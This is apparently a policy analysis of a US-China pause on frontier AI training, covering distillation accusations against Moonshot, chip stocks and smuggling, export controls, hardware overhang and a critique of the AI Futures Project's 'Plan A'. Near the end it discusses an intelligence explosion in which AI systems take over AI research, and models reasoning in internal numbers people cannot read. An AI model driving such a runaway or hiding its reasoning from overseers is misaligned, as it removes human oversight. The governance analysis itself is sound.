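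A Moonshot employee responded to US claims of IP theft by noting that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply, along with outside experts who called the accusations political and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The Center for American Progress recounts that the US government took Fable off the market for weeks under export controls, so it may have been available before July 1, which would weaken the 15-day argument. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, still concludes from the timing that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

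In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The allegations don't necessarily contradict Lambert, since a company can collect a model's outputs, and even train on some of them, without gaining much.

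China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation was a common, neutral technique. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's threat of countermeasures and its claim that American companies also distill Chinese models. The Inkling case supports that claim, but Moonshot publishes its weights, while the American companies' terms of service restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. Chinese officials had been slightly more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at a July meeting in Chengdu they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

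### How much distillation contributes

The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In February 2026 it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, which Lambert considers too few to matter much. He estimates that the other two obtained 150–400 billion tokens (word fragments), which is enough to improve a model meaningfully. The set of examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3 contained 20 billion.

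SCSP reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks in the spring, to operators linked to Alibaba. At Lambert's assumed length per exchange, that would be roughly 290–720 billion tokens.

The amount of output a developer collects from a stronger model is a poor guide to how much it benefits, though. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1, and Lambert writes that a strong teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse. SCSP also warns that the narrowing gap on capability tests can't show how much distillation contributed. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

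Epoch AI gives the most useful estimate. It looks at how much less compute or data distilled models need for similar performance, and guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. A threefold saving would be worth 6 to 11 months under the earlier rule of thumb that a factor of two is worth 4 to 7 months.

The loss from ending distillation would probably be smaller than that, because Chinese companies would find substitutes. American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and the Zyphra researcher sees no reason why Chinese companies couldn't do the same. Chinese companies distill mainly because it is cheaper and easier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts only a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for large technology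 companies with their own data. Distillation is therefore probably worth a few months of progress to China, and its value is falling as reinforcement learning takes up more of training.

### The one-year estimate

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if only the United States halted. This is longer than the 4-to-8-month American lead because China relies on copying, and it would have less and less left to copy as it approached the fixed American frontier.

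A simple model makes it possible to check whether these numbers fit together. Let g be the gap, measured in months of American progress at its usual speed. Suppose that Chinese companies working alone would progress at a fraction s of the American speed, and that copying adds kg, so that a wider gap gives them more to copy. While both countries train, the gap is steady when s + kg = 1. If the United States halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of s + kg and closes after

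T = g₀ × ln(1/s) / (1 − s)

where g₀ is the gap at the start.

| Chinese speed without copying (s) | Catch-up from a 4-month lead | From a 6-month lead | From an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |

With a six-month lead, the group's estimate of a year implies that China would progress at only a fifth of the American speed without copying. That isn't absurd, since the earlier example gives almost the same fraction. There, the United States had ten times China's compute and the same number of researchers, and its research effort was 4.6 times China's.

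But the evidence on distillation suggests a higher value, because Chinese companies do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, publish original methods and could replace much of the data they now copy. A value of 0.5 gives a catch-up time of about eight months, so a range of 8 to 12 months seems reasonable, with the AI Futures Project's figure at the long end. All of these numbers depend on China keeping its access to American models and having enough chips to train a model at the American level.

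### Who gains from a ceiling and who from a halt

If the ceiling were set at the level of the best American model, Chinese companies could keep training and would have a fixed target to copy. The effect on the American lead in models would be almost exactly the same as if only the United States stopped training. In the simple model, a six-month lead shrinks to between half a month and two months after half a year, for any s between 0.2 and 0.8. After a year, it is gone or nearly gone. The United States would still have more chips and might have better unpublished methods.

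Under a total halt, Chinese companies could not use what they learned to train new models, so the American lead in models would last as long as the halt did. They would also stop seeing new frontier models, which now show them what is possible. If an American researcher found a better training method during the halt, Chinese companies would have no new model to show them that it worked and no outputs to copy. Discoveries would still spread through papers, hiring and theft, but probably more slowly than they do now.

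Chinese researchers could more easily learn the methods that American companies already had when the halt began. The cases of o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest that rivals can work out a major advance in four to seven months once they know it exists. Those rivals could run experiments, but a total halt would forbid them, so the same work would take longer and some of it would have to wait until the halt ended. Even so, a halt of a year or two would give Chinese researchers time to understand much of how the best American models were built.

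They could also keep collecting outputs from those models, since inference would continue. If companies could use their chips only to serve customers, they would have more capacity to sell and a strong reason to sell it widely. A ban on buying AI-generated data would be hard to enforce here, because inspectors would struggle to tell which customers were saving answers for later training.

A longer collection period would help China only modestly. If 4 billion tokens are enough to copy much of a model's reasoning, a company could gather them in the first weeks. It would learn more by training a student model on some of the data and finding out what the model still couldn't do than by collecting more, but a total halt would rule that out.

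When training resumed, Chinese companies would be better prepared than when they stopped, but they would still have to run their experiments, pretrain a model and do reinforcement learning. American companies would resume at the same time with stronger models. China would therefore gain most from a ceiling at the American level. A total halt would suit the United States better, although it would lose some of its advantage in methods.

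A ceiling on experiments alone would fall between the two. It would let Chinese companies test which American methods they had understood correctly, which would shorten their preparation for the end of the pause. Under the same rule, American companies could run experiments to find new methods, with about ten times as much compute.

### Better security and the later lead

The AI Futures Project also argues that a slowdown could eventually leave the United States further ahead. The group writes that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might obtain it soon afterwards. Taking time to improve security at today's level of AI capability could leave the United States with a larger lead when much more powerful models arrive. This argument is about a slowdown within the United States, but it partly applies to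 a mutual pause.

In the simple model, the steady lead is (1 − s)/k, where k is the rate of copying. If better security halved k, a six-month lead would eventually grow to twelve months. In its policy paper, Anthropic gives a similar figure: a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States blocked China's access to smuggled or offshore chips and its illicit access to American models. That figure depends partly on chips, so security alone might achieve less.

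How quickly the US lead would grow after a pause depends on the form of the pause. If a total halt preserved the six-month lead and copying was half as effective afterwards, the lead would grow to eight or nine months within a year of resumption. If a ceiling had first brought the two countries to parity, the United States would need 10 to 17 months of training to regain its six-month lead. Both ranges cover values of s from 0.2 to 0.5. A year is a long time if AI research is speeding up, so the security argument is much stronger for a total halt than for a ceiling.

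Halving the rate of copying would be difficult, too. Better security could stop the theft of weights and code, but it would do nothing about papers and little about what researchers remember when they change jobs. It also wouldn't stop distillation, because the outputs a competitor copies are the product customers pay for. Lambert thinks blocking distillation entirely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models. They could restrict that access to approved customers, but during a pause existing models would be their main source of revenue.

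The risk of theft would also be high in the first months of a pause, while security was still weak. A stolen model is normally out of date within months because its developer trains a better one. During a total halt it would remain the best in the world until training resumed, so thieves would have more reason to try. One successful theft of weights would immediately erase the American lead in models, and American companies could not respond by training a new model. The accusations against Moonshot concerned outputs and chips, which are much less valuable than weights.

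Inspections might give China more chances to obtain American model weights or methods. To prove compliance, American companies might have to give auditors trusted by China access to data centers and chip-use records. The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to need more such access than a domestic rule, and some versions of an agreement would require companies to publish their research. Unless engineers find a way to verify compliance without exposing weights or methods, inspections could cancel part of the gain in security.

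Companies could also improve their security without a pause, so a pause would only give them more time. That time would matter if the security work takes a year or two and much more powerful models would otherwise arrive before it is finished. The argument is therefore plausible for a total halt that begins after companies have secured their most valuable weights, but weak for a ceiling or for a halt that begins while those weights are still easy to steal.

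## Chips made and stored while training is stopped

Running a copied or stolen model takes chips, and improving it takes many more. Chip factories would stay open during a training pause, so the chip stock (K in the formula for effective compute) would keep growing on both sides. At 2026 rates, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise slightly over a two-year pause. Large sales of American chips to China, or a steep fall in American orders, would make the ratio fall instead.

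### From a design to a powered data center

Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips. A foundry prints the design onto silicon wafers and cuts them into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which can't buy the most advanced printing machines because of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process.

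A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it. A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on a piece of silicon that connects them with thousands of tiny wires. The finished chips go into servers in a data center with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

A shortage at any of these stages limits the whole chain. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that counts of finished chips don't show which stage is short. In China, the shortage is currently in memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies for its Ascend AI chips, and that SMIC would have advanced capacity for at least 60,000 a month in 2026. But according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese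 company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume as of late November.

Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make its Ascend chips. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before an American ban took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these were enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips and will run out in 2026.

China's factories are also slower. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. If China decided on the first day of a one-year pause to make more chips, the extra chips would arrive only in the last four months.

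### What each side adds in a year

Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's H100e is its peak operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The unit doesn't account for memory or software. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so the unit probably overstates what Chinese chips can do.

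| Source of chips | Additions in 2026, in millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, worldwide | 23 |
| Google, worldwide | about 6 |
| Huawei | 0.9 |
| Cambricon, another Chinese designer | up to 0.3 |
| Licensed Nvidia chips inside mainland China | about 0.1 |
| Chips smuggled into China | perhaps 0.3 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia (1.5 million against 5.9 million), but that Huawei's chips provide less than 4% as much computing power in total. It estimates that half of Huawei's chips use slower, non-HBM memory, and these are suitable for only some inference work. Another 240,000 use Chinese HBM, according to Epoch AI, though that estimate may be too high if Downing is right.

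Google's figure is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter. If the first quarter was like the second and the fourth is like the third, the year's total will be 6 million. Cambricon's figure assumes that the company meets its target of 500,000 chips and that each performs like an average Ascend. That is generous, given the shortages of foundry capacity and memory that Tom's Hardware describes.

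Licensed sales look much larger on paper than in practice. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that its chairman was making the license records public (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). The records show approval for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

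Beijing then kept most of the chips out of mainland China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026).

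The Reuters figure for chips stored in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, that is roughly 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia sold most of the stored chips in other quarters or the Reuters figure is too high. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more.

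Smuggling is even harder to measure. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026, *Diversion and resale*). Epoch AI's 90% range for the true total is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records give some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*). Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

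Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.7 million H100e by counting chips, including rented ones, and at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute Chinese companies' work requires. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips, so it may rent around 0.7 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available, so there are many more to rent.

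In mid-November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that could shrink this channel (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licenses (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

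### How the stocks move

Suppose the United States holds 10 units of compute and adds 10 a year, while China holds 1 and adds 1.5. After one year they hold 20 and 2.5, a ratio of 8 to 1. After two years they hold 30 and 4, or 7.5 to 1. The ratio has fallen by a quarter from its initial 10 to 1, but the gap has grown from 9 units to 26.

If n is the amount each country adds per year, the ratio after T years is:

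(K_US + n_US × T) / (K_CN + n_CN × T)

As T grows, the ratio of stocks moves toward the ratio of yearly additions, n_US / n_CN, which is 6.7 in this example. The ratio of stocks therefore falls only if it starts above n_US / n_CN.

In 2026, the ratio of US to Chinese compute additions was higher than the ratio of their existing stocks. Epoch AI's customs data indicate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Applied to the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, these shares give 14.4 million and 2 million, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If the United States also received 72% of what Nvidia and Google made in 2026, it added 21 million H100e, while China added about 1.6 million. That is a ratio of 13 to 1, close to the Institute for Progress's projection of 10 to 1 with smuggling.

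By the end of 2026 the United States would hold about 35 million H100e and China about 3.6 million, a ratio of 9.7 to 1 and a gap of 31 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone means the ratio could be from 8 to 11 across Epoch AI's range. The table starts from these stocks and shows where they would stand after a two-year pause.

| During the pause | US stock | Chinese stock | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
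| Both sides add chips at the 2026 rate | 77 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 70 |
| Same, and Beijing admits the 600,000 H200s | 77 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 70 |
| Same, but China may buy a tenth of Nvidia's output | 72 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 61 |
| American additions fall by half | 56 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 49 |
| Chinese additions double every year, American ones stay flat | 77 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 64 |
| Additions double every year on both sides | 161 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 148 |

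Stocks and gaps are in millions of H100e. In the row where China buys from Nvidia, each chip it buys is one fewer for American buyers, because demand exceeds what Nvidia can supply.

By the earlier rule of thumb for converting compute into months, continuing at the 2026 rate would add about a month to the American lead. Letting China buy a tenth of Nvidia's output would cut the lead the US held at the start of the pause by two and a half to four months, which is a large part of it.

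### The ratio, the gap and the largest cluster

The ratio of the two countries' chip stocks is the better measure for the race to train stronger models. Progress depends on multiplying compute, so a country with a tenth of the other's stock is about equally far behind whether the stocks are 10 and 1 or 100 and 10. The ratio would also determine most of either side's advantage in the first training runs after the pause.

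The absolute gap matters more for inference, which most chips would be running during the pause. It determines how many more users, programming agents or military analysts' queries one country can serve than the other. If chip additions continued at the 2026 rate, the United States could run inference on 70 million more H100e than China by the end of the pause, up from 31 million at the start.

Operations per second, however, are a poor measure of inference capacity. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth is often the limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone, measured by memory bandwidth, to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. That is still tiny, but measured in operations per second, the 2028 share is only about 1%.

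*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts more weight on how many chips a country can gather in one cluster than on its national total, much as Heim did. According to the paper, China could already match American training clusters of about 100,000 chips, and possibly clusters several times larger.

China could match the largest clusters more easily when they were smaller. According to Epoch AI's data, the largest data center had a capacity of 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, and the largest capacity has doubled every seven months. At that pace, it would now be about 1.7 million, equal to nearly half of China's total AI computing capacity. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China could combine several sites for one training run, but the engineering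 would be more difficult, and it would have to take chips from other companies and from paying users.

CSIS's argument is strongest for a pause that still allows training runs up to a fixed size. China's chip stock would grow from 3.6 million to 6.8 million in two years, so China could carry out almost twice as many runs of that size at once, regardless of how many chips the United States added in the same period.

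### Orders, electricity and age

Companies might buy fewer chips during a training pause. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, and new computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But if the pause required all compute to serve customers, a company that had used half of its chips for training and experiments could sell twice as much inference from the first day, an increase close to a year's growth in supply. If customers didn't want that much, the company would have little reason to order more chips.

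American cloud companies also depend more on outside money than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle's capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders who expected no better models for two years might well hesitate to lend. Any fall in chip orders would probably be smaller in China, where companies can't get as many chips as they want and Beijing is pushing them toward domestic ones.

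This is the most plausible way for the ratio to fall without any change in export policy. Even so, if American additions dropped by half for two years, the United States would lose only one to two months of its lead. A crisis over Taiwan could reduce the lead much more, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there.

Electricity could also slow American additions, since chips can't run without power. But new chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell. If the claim holds, a company that couldn't connect a new building could replace the Blackwell chips in an old one with Rubin chips and get about five times the compute from the same power supply.

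China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can more easily power large numbers of inefficient chips. This advantage would matter little during a short pause, because China would run out of memory for its chips long before it ran out of electricity.

Stored chips wear out slowly but soon fall behind newer ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that past generations of chips remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years. If yearly additions to the stock grow 2.5-fold each year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the total (1/2.5⁴), so retiring them barely reduces the stock. Retirement would matter much more if production were flat, because a quarter of the stock would then reach the end of its four-year useful life every year.

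China's stock has grown more slowly and is older on average. CSIS counts 790,000 chips that Nvidia sold to China before a ban in 2023, all of which will be past the four-year mark by the end of 2027. The H200 came out in March 2024, so the ones in Hong Kong have little more than a year left by the same standard. They could still run inference after a two-year pause, but they would have lost most of their usefulness for training.

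### How far China's factories could catch up

Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because most of the planned improvement comes from larger packages and Nvidia's packages are growing too. Huawei also intends to stack layers of logic, but its first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

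Memory is improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei would have with Chinese HBM alone, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap nearly 200-fold. For 2028 it expects factors of 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100-fold. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e a year, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

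The row in which Chinese additions double every year is therefore a pessimistic case for the United States. Huawei almost doubled the number of chips it made in 2026, but mostly by using slower memory and the last of its foreign HBM.

A much longer pause could start to shrink the American advantage. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e. If Nvidia's output had stayed at its 2028 level, the ratio of additions would then be about 7 to 1, which is lower than the present ratio of stocks.

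### Export controls during a pause

People who want a slowdown disagree sharply about whether the United States should keep its export controls while one is in force. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the AI industry must slow itself down and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The reasoning is that a country can safely stop only if its rival can't overtake it in the meantime. With ten times China's compute, the United States could lose several months to delays or cheating and still be ahead, but with three times, it would have much less room for error and more reason to refuse a pause or leave it early.

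Stan reports that Chinese commerce ministry officials responded that the essay showed an American drive for "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. This objection has some force, because Chinese officials can reasonably ask what they are being offered if China has to stop training while the United States adds 13 times as many chips. If they refuse a pause on those terms, the race continues as before, with the controls protecting the American advantage.

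Critics also argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are taking over the domestic market as Nvidia retreats. Huang, who has a commercial interest, has called giving up that market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive.

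So far the effect is weak. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, couldn't complete the run, and went back to Nvidia chips. A training pause would slow this learning further, because developers could find faults only in the inference software.

The chips in Hong Kong are stronger evidence against the critics. Washington had approved the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing still kept them out to reduce its dependence on American technology. China is evidently pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not the United States sells to it. The controls may have led to that policy, but relaxing them now would probably not end it.

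Controls on chips and manufacturing equipment also take effect at different speeds. Chip sales change China's stock within months. Equipment sales would change what SMIC and China's memory makers could produce several years later, when the ratio of American to Chinese additions to chip stocks might already be turning against the United States. In a deal for a pause of one or two years, American negotiators could therefore offer older chips with fairly little loss of lead, but should be much more reluctant to offer equipment. Offering the 600,000 H200s would shorten the American lead by less than a month, but China would give little in return because Beijing can already admit those chips whenever it likes. An offer large enough to interest China, such as a tenth of Nvidia's output, would shorten the lead by months.

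## The jump in capability when training resumes

Companies would use the chips they install during a training pause to serve customers, and could switch them to training when the pause ends. This stored-up training capacity is called a hardware overhang. It could make the first model trained after the pause much stronger than the last one before it, without the usual series of models in between. Both countries would have an overhang, so resuming training a few weeks or months before the other side would matter much more than a lead of that length does today.

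### The size of the overhang

Let R₀ be the compute of the largest training run before the pause. Suppose that the compute a developer can put into one run grows by a factor g each year for as long as companies keep building. After a pause of T years, the first run can use up to

R₀ × g^T

and the overhang is the factor g^T. Only chips that a developer can really train on count toward it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, explained on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that limiting the bandwidth between a data center's chips makes it extremely inefficient for training. Chips installed that way would add little to the overhang until engineers rewired them. The formula also assumes that a developer gives the same share of its chips to the run as before. A developer that stopped its experiments and served fewer customers could go further.

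The result depends heavily on g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. But part of that growth came from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which it makes little economic sense to extend them. Without longer runs, g would be about 3.6.

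Chip sales suggest a lower value. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of chips would eventually grow at the same rate. In the lowest case, companies keep buying chips at the 2026 rate, which would multiply the American stock by 2.2 in two years.

Better algorithms would add the factor a^(fT) from the earlier section on research, so the jump in effective compute is

J = g^T × a^(fT)

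The table assumes that efficiency normally triples in a year (a = 3) and that half of this growth survives the pause (f = 0.5). The first number in each cell is the growth in hardware alone, and the number in parentheses includes algorithms.

| Growth in compute for training | 6-month pause | 2-year pause | 5-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2.2 (2.9) | 25 (75) | 3,100 (49,000) |
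| 3.6 times a year | 1.9 (2.5) | 13 (39) | 600 (9,400) |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.6 (2.1) | 6.3 (19) | 98 (1,500) |
| Chip purchases stay at the 2026 rate | 1.3 (1.7) | 2.2 (6.6) | 4 (62) |

The five-year column is the least reliable. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of preparation, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A developer also cannot safely assume that a run a thousand times larger than its last one will work. If gw's account of OpenAI's slow years is right, the company needed about two years to make a single pretraining scale-up succeed.

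After a pause, companies put their new chips to use in one large step instead of several smaller ones, but they have no more chips than they would have had otherwise. With g = 5 and a = 3, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. A first run with 75 times the effective compute would therefore recover about 19 of the 24 months of progress lost to a two-year pause. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is 22 points, equal to the gap between GPT-4o and o3. If chip purchases stayed flat, the first run would recover only about 8 months, or 10 points.

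(A factor of two is worth about three months in this calculation, a little less than in the rougher rule of thumb for comparing countries.)

### The 2023 debate about overhangs

In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Opponents argued that chips would pile up during the pause and progress would leap forward afterwards, giving society less chance to adapt than a series of smaller steps would. Supporters replied that chips would accumulate more slowly during a pause, because impressive new models persuaded investors to pay for them. Later that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought money in the Gulf for new chip factories, which fitted the supporters' argument well.

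According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Companies still earned little from running models, so a training pause that spring would have removed much of the reason to buy chips.

That reply is weaker now that demand for inference exceeds supply. Many chips are also used for things other than the best language models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* lists image generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. A pause on frontier training would not affect most orders for those chips. But the leading developers' share is rising. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

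Revenue is also still small compared with investment. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its latest scenario compares Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, with the $148.4 billion of capital investments that the largest cloud companies made in the first quarter of that year. At May's rate, three months of Anthropic's revenue would cover about 8% of that investment. Including other developers' revenue would raise the share, but investors are still paying for growth that hasn't happened yet, and some of them expect it to come from better models.

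A pause today would probably slow chip purchases without stopping them, so the bottom two rows of the table are the most plausible. In those rows, the first run after a two-year pause would have 7 to 19 times the effective compute of the last run before it, and would deliver 8 to 13 months of normal progress at once.

### The dry-tinder argument

The overhang could be much larger under an agreement that encouraged companies to build chips. The AI Futures Project recommends one in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems that do the research even faster. In the scenario, the United States and China hold back software from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. This delays superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything as well as faster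 and cheaper, from 2030 to 2040.

The main criticism of this design is *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which the research organization Forethought published in July 2026. It compares the two governments to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with dry wood. In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that. Forethought calculates that compute rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement broke down, AI systems could use all of that compute to speed up AI research.

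The danger depends on how much faster research becomes with more compute. If ten times the compute makes it m times faster, then C times the compute makes it faster by a factor of

C^(log₁₀ m)

Forethought uses m = 5, which it attributes to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo guessed about 3 on Lawfare's podcast. The choice makes a large difference after a ten-thousandfold increase. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last, assuming it would have taken a year with 2030 compute.

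| When the deal breaks down | Compute since 2030 | Duration if m = 5 | Duration if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4–5 days |

Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Plan A lets companies study new algorithms if they publish them, and regulators then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

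Forethought concedes that this matters little to someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly end in human extinction. It matters much more to someone who thinks that, without a deal, a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, because the agreement might then cause the event it was meant to prevent.

The shortest durations are hard to believe. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips won't speed it up. For a year of research to fit into 14 hours, those steps would have to take less than 14 hours in total. If they took even 5% of the original year, the explosion would last at least 18 days. Developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point, because each parameter update depends on the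 one before. The estimate of six weeks for 2033 seems much more reasonable than 14 hours for 2040, though it is still alarmingly short.

Kokotajlo accepts that the problem is real. The AI Futures Project's main answer is to build the new data centers so that either country could destroy them if the deal failed, which would leave both with roughly the chips they had at the start. Without that safeguard, the group's case for adding chips would be much weaker.

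The group also has reason to prefer progress through chips, since governments can find large numbers of chips more easily than they can contain an idea. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research. In a reply to commenters, the AI Futures Project argues that such a project would fall far behind if progress depended mostly on compute. If progress came mostly from algorithms, the project could copy them and keep up more easily.

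### Restraining hardware instead of software

Forethought leans toward the reverse arrangement, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If the agreement then collapsed, much less computing capacity would have built up. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas changing course under Plan A would mean persuading companies to destroy data centers worth enormous sums.

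The arrangement has safety drawbacks. With less compute, developers would have more reason to use smaller models that reason in internal numbers people can't read, rather than very large models that reason in text people can check. Better algorithms would also probably reach secret projects. Forethought suggests tightening security and favoring algorithms that work well only at large scale, so that a small project would gain little by stealing them.

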